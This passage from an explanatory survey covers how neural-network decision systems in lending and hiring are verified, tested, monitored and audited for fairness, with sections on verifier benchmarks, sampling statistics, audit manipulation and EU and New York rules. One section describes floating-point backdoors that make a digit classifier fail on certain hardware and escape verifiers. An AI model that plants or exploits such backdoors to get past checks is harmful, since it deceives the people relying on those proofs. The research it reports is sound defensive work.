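*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that finding such counterexamples in ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a counterexample confirms it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

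The proof shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when all three are false. The network adds up these values for all n clauses. It can output n only if some choice of inputs satisfies every clause, so a fast method for checking any ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT fast. A few extra units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.

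In the worst case, a solver has to try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the number of linear problems to solve can therefore grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. With 300 ReLUs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, postpones these choices. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and fixes those violations one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after several fixes have failed. Meanwhile, it calculates tighter limits on each unit's total, which often show that the unit is always active or always inactive. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

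Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds on each of eight simple questions, while the best general-purpose solver answered only three within four hours. One harder property took a total of about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

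Another property stated that the "clear of conflict" advisory, which tells an aircraft to stay on course, should never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. These counterexamples were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the aircraft might already have been turning, so the property was stricter than it needed to be.

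### What verification tools can handle now

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days, now had a time limit of just under two minutes each.

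α,β-CROWN computes limits on the network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. If the limits are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. This is called branch and bound, and graphics processors can handle many parts at the same time.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its problems concern only small changes to a particular image, in some cases to a single pixel. Problems that cover every possible input use much smaller networks. In one set, the task is to determine whether a control system is safe in every state within its limits, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A rule about all possible loan applicants is closer to this second kind of problem.

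Difficulty also depends on how the network was trained. The competition included image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems about these classifiers, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each problem. For one classifier, the failure rate was 14%. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also hard to verify. The competition's two image transformers have only two and three layers.

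Fairness rules that compare two applicants have become easier to write because a version of the competition's standard specification language released in 2026 can describe several uses of the same network in one rule. With earlier versions, engineers had to merge the copies of the network first, as *CertiFair* does.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

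### Why a loop is harder than one decision

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes between checking a single decision and checking what happens over many steps. Standard network verifiers can check a single decision, because they only need to determine whether some input in a given region leads to a forbidden action. Checking many steps also requires a model of how each decision changes the next situation.

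Small errors in the calculated limits then accumulate. Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates is x, between 0 and 0.1. Each month a policy outputs a correction u = x, and the next month's gap is x − 0.5u. The gap therefore halves every month and is at most 0.0001 after ten months.

A simple verifier that records only the range of x and the range of u loses the fact that they are equal. It has to allow for x = 0 with u = 0.1, and for x = 0.1 with u = 0, so its range for the next gap is −0.05 to 0.1. The range becomes 1.5 times as wide each month. After eight months it is wider than the whole scale from −1 to 1, so the verifier can't prove anything about a system that works perfectly.

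Better tools track the relationship between x and u, but for a real network they can usually do so only approximately, so some error still builds up. They can divide the starting region into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces grows quickly.

This limits proofs about loops to far smaller networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests its method on nine standard control problems. The controllers include a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 ReLUs and another network with layers of 100, 100 and 20. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses controllers with half as many units as those in standard benchmarks, the same number, and twice as many. Marzari and colleagues note that there are still no standard benchmarks for checking reinforcement learning policies over many steps.

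Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the verifier has to determine which memory states can occur. A lender would face this problem if its policy relied on a record of earlier violations, as some constrained training methods do.

A loop with few states is an exception. The simulated lender in the first section has only 20, so engineers can run the policy on each one and record its choices, however large the network is. With the policy fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and software can calculate the exact probability of a violation over any number of steps. But a real application might have 30 fields, and if each could take ten values, there would be 10³⁰ possible applications, too many to check one by one.

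Some tools search for all the inputs on which a policy fails, so a lender could see which applicants are affected. In the two-unit network, those inputs were the incomes from 0.5 to 0.625. Finding all of them exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample. On a small aircraft task in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe, which combines calculated limits with random sampling, found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

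### Proofs of fairness for classifiers

The proof for the two-unit network established a form of individual fairness in which people who differ only in their group get the same decision. A program called Fairify, by Biswas and Rajan (2023), can prove this kind of property for a classifier over its entire input space. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with a network that Fairify has proved fair and trains it in a way designed to preserve fairness. By comparison, classifiers trained in the ordinary way violated individual fairness for more than 74% of cases in a law-school dataset, though for only about 3% in a census dataset.

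Proving group fairness requires information about who will apply, unlike proving individual fairness. Suppose incomes in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and incomes in group B from 0 to 0.8. The original two-unit network, which provably treats the groups equally at every income, approves 50% of A and 37.5% of B, so it misses demographic parity by 12.5 percentage points. If both groups had the same income distribution, the same network would satisfy demographic parity exactly.

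A proof of demographic parity has to assume a distribution of applicants, and it no longer holds if that distribution changes. A proof of equal opportunity also requires assumptions about who would repay. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) say that fairness often can't be proved in advance for realistic systems, which may have complex learned components and many possible inputs. They propose checking the decisions as the system makes them.

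### When the deployed program differs from the proof

Most network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the computer can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic the answer is 1. The order matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in either format.

Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide backdoors. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added units that compute sums like the one above. The results depend on the kind of computer running the network, and the network misclassifies digits only on certain kinds. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11%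 when it processed them one at a time.

They then gave the altered networks to ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten detected the easiest backdoor that depended on the order of addition, but none detected the hardest one or the one that depended on precision.

These were deliberate attacks. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding normally matters only for inputs very close to a decision boundary. Even so, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that current verifiers produce. The paper discusses verifying the program that carries out the calculation, rather than the mathematical network.

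Szász and colleagues explain that a proof can cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. This requires a system that always calculates in the same order, and many systems do not. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) describes the existing remedies as far too inefficient for practical use. A lender could reduce the problem of ordinary rounding by sending applicants with scores very close to the threshold to a human reviewer, but this would not help with a backdoor.

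### Retraining and the cost of proofs

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. In the two-unit network, changing a single weight from 1 to 0.8 made the proven property false. A lender that retrains every month therefore has to prove the property again each time, and it needs a plan for when the proof fails or the software runs out of time, such as keeping the previous policy.

Verification software can sometimes reuse earlier work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that records combinations of active and inactive units that a solver has already ruled out. This made later checks of the same network up to 1.9 times as fast, but the method doesn't cover networks whose weights have changed. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites several methods for transferring parts of a proof to a similar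 network.

AI has sharply lowered the cost of another kind of proof, written in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step against fixed logical rules. Mathematicians and programmers used to write these proofs by hand. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI agents converted two proofs into machine-checked form. Each came to about 2,000 lines and cost about $140 in model usage, not counting the time of the people who guided the agents. In a much larger project, an AI system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines to verify the prize-winning proofs on sphere packing, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

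Proof assistants are useful for checking theorems about algorithms and the code that enforces rules. One would have rejected the flawed argument behind Makarova and Abbas's theorem. But answering a question about a particular trained network still requires searching through its units, which can take exponential time.

AI has helped here mainly by writing better search software. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 problems solved, was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Users don't have to trust the AI-written code if the tool also outputs evidence that a separate program can check. *TorchLean* (2026) takes this approach with untrusted outside solvers, checking their results with a small program in the proof assistant Lean.

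*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues that AI is removing the work of writing specifications and proofs, while checking a proof still takes little effort. Checking that the specification matches what people meant still takes a lot of effort. *EconCSLib*, a library of AI-assisted proofs from economics and computer science, had 986,391 lines of Lean code in July 2026. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that Lean had checked the proofs, but people had done little to check that the translated theorems matched the original papers.

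### How many runs without a violation are enough

Sampling treats the policy as a black box, so the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the size of the network. It also doesn't require access to the weights, which makes it useful to outside auditors.

Suppose a policy breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough runs that a policy with p = 0.0001 would pass at most 5% of the time:

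0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8

To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 runs without a violation. The approximation 3/p, where p is the rate to be ruled out, gives 30,000. If one violation occurs in 29,956 runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate rises to about 1 in 6,300. Getting it back below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,400 runs in total, with no further violations.

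A run is a complete trace, so if the rule concerns a year of lending, the tester needs 29,956 separate years. A simulator can produce them easily, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. A lender with 100 branches that operate independently would need about 300 years to collect them from real lending.

### How many people it takes to measure a gap

Measuring a difference between two groups needs a different calculation. If n people from each group apply and each has a 50% chance of approval, the variance of each group's observed approval rate is 0.25/n. The variances add, so the variance of the gap is 0.5/n. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard deviations. For a margin of one percentage point,

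1.96 × √(0.5/n) = 0.01

n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 19,208

The lender therefore needs about 19,208 people from each group. A margin of five percentage points would require only 769 per group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. But 769 would not be enough to check a limit of 0.05, because the true gap could be 0.07 when the observed gap was 0.02.

Sampling is slow when one group is small. In the bank data used to test fairness shields, 2.6% of people belonged to the smaller group. With that share, a lender would need about 379,000 applicants, about 9,900 of them from the smaller group, for a margin of error of one percentage point. Checking equal opportunity would take even more applicants, because only people who would repay count.

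These figures use the normal approximation, which is accurate for large samples with rates near 50%. A more cautious formula works for any rate and any sample size. *RECREG* (2026) states that (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) sampled runs are enough to estimate a probability to within ε/2 with confidence 1 − δ. To estimate a single rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence (ε = 0.02, δ = 0.05), this formula gives 18,445 runs and the normal approximation gives 9,604.

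### Algorithms that can refuse to return a policy

Thomas and colleagues (2019) built this kind of test into training. They called the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* explains, a typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. The user defines unwanted behaviour as a quantity that must stay below a limit, and chooses an acceptable probability of error, such as 5%.
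2. The algorithm divides the data into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to train a candidate policy or model.
4. It uses the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the unwanted behaviour.
5. If that upper limit is low enough, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a lender requires a gap of at most 0.05, and a candidate has a gap of 0.03 on the second part of the data. With 2,000 people from each group and approval rates near 50%, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.03 + 1.645 × √(0.5/2,000) ≈ 0.056, so the algorithm returns no policy. With 4,000 people per group and the same gap, the larger sample lowers the upper limit to about 0.048, and the same candidate passes.

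Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of about 43,000 students at a Brazilian university, predicting grades from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions limited this difference with high confidence but were somewhat less accurate. The researchers also tested several group fairness measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity.

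The algorithm is guaranteed to return an unfair policy in at most 5% of runs. The share of unfair policies among those it returns can be higher. If every candidate a lender trains is slightly unfair, most runs will return nothing, but every policy returned will be unfair.

The 2025 extension applies this design to language models. Both it and Safe RLHF limit the average harmfulness of answers, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones, but only the extension includes the final test. The algorithm doesn't need to know the distribution of prompts in advance, but the guarantee is useful only if later prompts resemble the test data.

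### Dependence, drift and repeated tests

All these calculations assume that the observations are independent, that nothing changes between the test and deployment, and that the tester runs the test once. A decision loop can violate all three assumptions.

Decisions made on the same day may be correlated because they depend on the same interest rate or internal setting. Suppose a lender processes 100 people from each group per day, and any two decisions in the same group on the same day have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of each group's approval rate is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as large as with independent decisions. If the two groups vary separately, 19,208 people per group are only as informative as about 3,200 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points instead of one. In the worst case, 30,000 decisions made during one economic boom count as a single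 observation of how the policy behaves in booms.

Drift causes a different error, because a precise average can hide a recent change. If the gap is zero for nine months and 0.2 for the next three, the average over the year is 0.05, assuming the same number of people apply each month. With enough applicants, the lender can measure that average very accurately, but it is still 0.15 below the current gap. Retraining is an abrupt form of drift, so the 29,956 clean runs of an old policy don't give a statistical guarantee for a new one.

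Repeated testing gives unfair policies more chances to pass. If a lender trains 20 unfair policies and tests each one on new data at 95% confidence, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Reusing the same test data is even riskier, because engineers can adjust each new policy to fix whatever the last one failed on. The new policy may then pass the test but still be unfair to people outside the test data.

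Correcting for this can take as little as twice the number of runs per test. For an overall error probability of 5% across 20 tests, the lender can allow each test an error probability of 0.25%. A test with no violations then takes 59,912 runs instead of 29,956. The lender has to decide the number of tests in advance and use new runs for each one.

Checking results as they arrive is also repeated testing. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, a fair system has about a 19% chance of failing at least one. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because their margins of error hold for the whole run. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to sampling from MDPs.

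### What run-time monitors add

A proof or test before deployment is meant to cover all of a system's possible runs. The monitors by Henzinger and colleagues instead check whether the current run is fair. They work on systems whose internal workings are unknown, so a lender could use one on a model bought from another company.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool for lending, hiring and criminal justice. Users write fairness rules in RTLola, a language for describing calculations on streams of incoming data. The tool has operators for the conditional probabilities in rules such as demographic parity. The paper connects the tool to the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-stakes systems. A monitor can supply the information for that oversight, but somebody still needs the authority to stop the system.

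Cano and colleagues compare a decision-maker to a coin whose bias may change, and distinguish between the fairness of the tosses so far and the fairness of the coin itself. To estimate the coin's current bias, a monitor still has to assume something about how quickly that bias can change.

A common compromise is to count only recent decisions. With approval rates near 50%, a monitor that uses the last 200 people from each group has a margin of error of about 0.1, and one that uses the last 20,000 has a margin of about 0.01. Suppose a retrained model creates a gap of 0.2 in approval rates where there was none. The measured gap typically exceeds the margin after about 100 people per group with the short window, and after about 1,000 with the long one. If the new gap is only 0.02, the monitor with the short window will probably never detect it, while the one with the long window will need nearly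 10,000 people per group. Monitoring continuously requires somewhat wider margins, which make the delays longer.

A lender could run both windows at once, with a stricter confidence level for each. Either way, it will have made hundreds or thousands of unfair decisions before the alarm goes off, so it needs to keep records that identify the people affected so that it can reconsider their applications.

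## Checking by outsiders who do not control the system

Regulators, courts and researchers can use the same proofs and statistical tests as a lender, but they depend on the lender for the model, the records or the answers to their questions. What they can establish depends on which of these the lender provides and whether the material is genuine.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines several levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access covers the whole system. Outside-the-box access means contextual information, such as documents about how a company built the system. Auditors of lending and hiring may instead have to work from records of past decisions, either individual log entries or totals by group.

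| The auditor receives | It can establish | It can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group | The gap in approval rates | Whether similar applicants got similar decisions |
| A log of decisions | Gaps in any period or region, missed deadlines, inconsistent past decisions | How the lender would treat people who haven't applied |
| Answers to its own queries | Decisions on any applicant it can describe, including pairs who differ only in group | The gap among real applicants, unless the queries resemble them |
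| The model's weights and code | Whatever queries can show, plus proofs that cover every input | Who will apply, and whether the lender really uses this model |

All of this assumes that the lender hands over genuine material. Even if it does, an auditor can't check equal opportunity from a log, because the log shows repayment only for applicants who received loans, a problem known as selective labels.

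Having a model's weights, rather than only being able to query it, helps an auditor most when discrimination is rare. If one weight in the two-unit network from the previous section changes from 1 to 0.999, applicants from A and B with the same income get different decisions only when that income is between 0.5 and about 0.5005. An auditor who tests 100 random incomes has about a 5% chance of finding this difference, whereas a solver with the weights finds it at once.

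A model's weights don't show whether a shield or a member of staff changes its decisions afterwards. White-box access also typically excludes the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The paper argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the specific system and lets them test it end to end. It adds that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the operator answers the auditor in the same way as everyone else.

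### Answering an auditor with a different model

Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out. An operator that recognises the auditor's queries can then cheat as follows:

1. The auditor sends a list of test applicants.
2. The operator runs its real model on them and calculates the gap between the groups.
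3. It changes just enough answers to bring the gap within the limit, and sends the altered list.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from that list and passes the operator.
5. Real applicants continue to get decisions from the unaltered model.

Suppose the list has 200 people from each of groups A and B, the lender's model approves 60% of A and 30% of B, and the approval rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. If the lender changes 50 of its refusals in B to approvals, B's rate rises to 55% and the lender passes.

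Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proved that the number of false answers needed is at least

(true gap − limit) × number of people in the smaller group

rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 0.25 × 200 = 50. A lender only 0.01 over the limit would need just two false answers out of 400. If one group makes up a small part of the list, cheating is easier still, because each answer changes that group's rate more. Demographic parity is especially easy to fake because it depends only on the decisions, so the operator doesn't have to make them look accurate.

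Godinot and colleagues describe a related case involving Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for adverts. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted what they turned up, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than users did. Discrepancies can also arise without intent to deceive. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation on the platform in 2020.

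An operator can also mislead an auditor with genuine records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) considers an operator that holds the full dataset and chooses which records the auditor sees. Suppose a lender has decided 1,000 applications from each of two groups, approving 600 from group A and 300 from group B. It gives the auditor 300 approvals and 200 refusals from each group, so both approval rates in the sample are 60%. An authority with access to all 2,000 records could calculate the true gap of 30 percentage points or test whether the sample was representative.

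A lender can also cheat when it explains its decisions. It can use a simple model that gives the same decisions as the real one but leaves out group membership, and tell refused applicants that their income was too low. Researchers call such practices fairwashing, and some also use the term for falsified answers and selected data.

### How well auditors can detect false answers

To detect manipulation, an auditor needs some independent knowledge of what the real answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this knowledge is useless if the operator has it too. If the auditor accepts any answers that are fair and fit a public dataset well enough, the operator can submit answers that meet both conditions, whatever its real model does. The proof assumes only that such answers exist.

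The auditor can instead collect labelled cases in secret, for example from borrowers whose repayment history it knows. If the operator's answers differ from the labels too often, the auditor flags the operator as dishonest. This works when faking fairness also makes the answers less accurate. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a lender that pretends to approve both groups at the same rate has to give answers that differ from many of the labels.

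The test fails if the labels satisfy demographic parity. In the paper's geometric model, the smallest change that makes the operator's answers fair never moves them further from such labels, so the chance of detecting the change is zero. The chance rises as the labels depart from parity, or as the auditor tolerates less disagreement between the answers and the labels. But a stricter auditor may accuse honest operators. The theorem rules this out by assuming that an honest model always fits the labels well enough to pass.

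Another method is to plant canaries, which are queries whose real answers the auditor already knows. The auditor might have obtained those answers as an ordinary customer. If the operator changes the answer to any canary, the auditor catches it. For a list of n queries with m false answers and k canaries, Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the operator fails to recognise a canary. With 400 queries, 20 canaries and q = 1, a lender that falsifies 50 answers has a 93% chance of being caught, and one that falsifies two has about a 10% chance. If the lender recognises half of the canaries, the 93% falls to 72%. Canaries therefore expose large lies much more reliably than small ones.

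Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that forces the operator to lie more:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The operator answers all of them and sends a digest, a short code that lets the auditor detect any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor reads only the answers it wants, using private information retrieval. This is a form of encryption that returns an entry from a database without revealing to the database's owner which entry it was.

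An operator that knows the 400 queries can calculate the gap on those queries and change the minimum number of answers. If it doesn't know them, it needs a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 0.15, the true gap is 0.16, and the auditor picks 400 queries at random from 40,000, with equal numbers from each group. With approval rates near 50%, the gap in the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.05. To have a 95% chance of passing, the operator must reduce the gap in the whole set to about 0.068. That takes about 1,840 false answers, or 4.6% of the 40,000, compared with 0.5% of the 400 when it knows the queries. The chance that 20 canaries catch the operator rises from about 10% to 61%.

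Even if the queries are hidden, an operator could answer all 40,000 with a second, fair model, and only the canaries would reveal the switch. The protocol needs no changes to the model and little computing from the auditor, but it also requires a regulator who can make the operator answer the whole set.

Knowing what type of model the operator uses can also help. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies operators that may switch models after the audit if the new model gives the same answers to the audited queries. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model the operator could switch to has almost the same gap. For example, if a lender can only apply one cut-off to a credit score from 1 to 10, four well-chosen queries reveal the cut-off, and the lender can't change it without contradicting its answers. A large neural network is flexible enough to give the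 same answers to 400 audited queries and still treat everyone else differently.

These methods all assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who pool their results when one of them secretly works for the platform. That auditor can report false answers, so the average may make an unfair platform look fair even if the other auditors did their work properly.

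### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Companies often refuse to hand over a model because it is a trade secret. Two cryptographic tools can partly solve this problem. A commitment is a short code that the company calculates from the model's weights and a secret random number. It reveals practically nothing about the weights, but the company can't later substitute different weights that match it. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show outsiders that a statement about the committed model is true, without revealing anything else about the model.

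*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents a system called OATH, which certifies a model in these steps:

1. The lender trains a model in any way it likes.
2. It commits to the model and to a calibration dataset, a set of example applicants.
3. It adjusts the thresholds that turn the model's scores into decisions, so that the gap on the calibration dataset meets the fairness requirement.
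4. It proves in zero knowledge that the adjusted model has a gap at least as small as a correct run of the adjustment procedure would give.

OATH works with any classifier that produces scores, as long as it can be proved in zero knowledge that the classifier ran correctly. The verifier learns nothing about the weights or the training data.

Proving a separate run of the model for every example is slow. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by measuring fairness from the weights and aggregated information about the applicants. A linear score shows why that can be enough. If the score is w·x, where x lists the applicant's features and w their weights, then the difference between the groups' average scores is

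w·(average features of A − average features of B)

so nobody has to run the model on individual people. For neural networks, the calculation uses quantities such as the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can magnify a difference between two inputs.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets the public verify the fairness of a fully connected neural network while its weights stay secret. FairZK produced a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, and was the first such system to handle a model of that size. The model is about a third of the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

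The largest weakness of these proofs is that they don't verify the input data. A commitment prevents the lender from changing its calibration dataset later, but doesn't show that the people in it exist or resemble real applicants. The lender could commit to the 1,000 selected records from the earlier example and get a valid proof of a gap of zero. FairZK doesn't need a particular dataset, but someone must still supply the aggregated information. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* makes the same point about proofs that auditors produce, which show that the computation is correct but not that its inputs are the model's real answers.

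A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the calibration data itself, or by requiring a credit bureau to sign each record. Neither would prove that the lender uses the committed model for real decisions. To show that, the lender would have to attach a proof to each decision, and applicants or an auditor would have to check those proofs. Godinot and colleagues cite work on certificates that cover data received during deployment, and point out that cryptographic methods usually need the operator's cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

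FairZK's proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, while most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic. The two round differently, so the deployed program may differ from the one in the proof, as with the network proofs in the previous section. Each retrained model also needs a new commitment and a new proof.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Apart from outright bans, the EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk.

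These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for hiring and credit on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation signed on 8 July, postponed them. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now apply to hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They will apply to high-risk AI built into the regulated products listed in the Act's Annex I from 2 August 2028.

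The duties include data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider must test its system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. It must also examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the system must keep automatic logs. Article 15 also covers decision loops. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs.

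The Act requires tests and documents but not mathematical proof. It doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify whether to use demographic parity or equal opportunity. A lender could define its own metric and threshold, provided they suit the system's purpose.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before release. The amended text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as "demonstrating whether the requirements" for high-risk systems "have been fulfilled". The 2024 text lets providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own systems. National authorities can check the systems later, with access to documents and datasets. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks were insufficient.

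A learning system can change after its assessment without having to be assessed again. The Act counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. So a lender that planned for monthly retraining in its first assessment may not have to repeat it each month, even though any proof about the old weights would be out of date. Providers must also monitor their systems after release and correct problems they find.

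Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more precise. The law presumes that a system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A company can use that standard to organise its testing, but it still has to choose the fairness test and the pass mark itself.

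### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers choose people to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

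The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 60% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares scoring rates instead.

The law requires the tool to be tested and the results published, but the tool doesn't have to pass. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 must publish that ratio and can then keep using the tool under this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

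The auditor normally works from records of past use, which may come from several employers. Combining records can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and nine others each select 40 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 at the first employer but 0.99 in the combined data. The first employer can still rely on the combined audit if it contributed its records.

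Other rules leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. The auditor can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city doesn't approve auditors, but they must not have helped develop or use the tool, and they must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. An audit is valid for a year, so an employer's tool can change considerably before the next one.

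It is also hard to tell which employers are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. An outsider can't tell whether the others broke the law or used no tool that it covers.

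The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, which an outsider could detect from public documents without access to any model or log.

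The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* reported that the department had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. A demonstration would show inspectors how a tool works, but to find out whether it works the same way on real candidates, they would still need records the employer hadn't selected.

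## Meta's housing adverts: a learned fairness controller under court oversight

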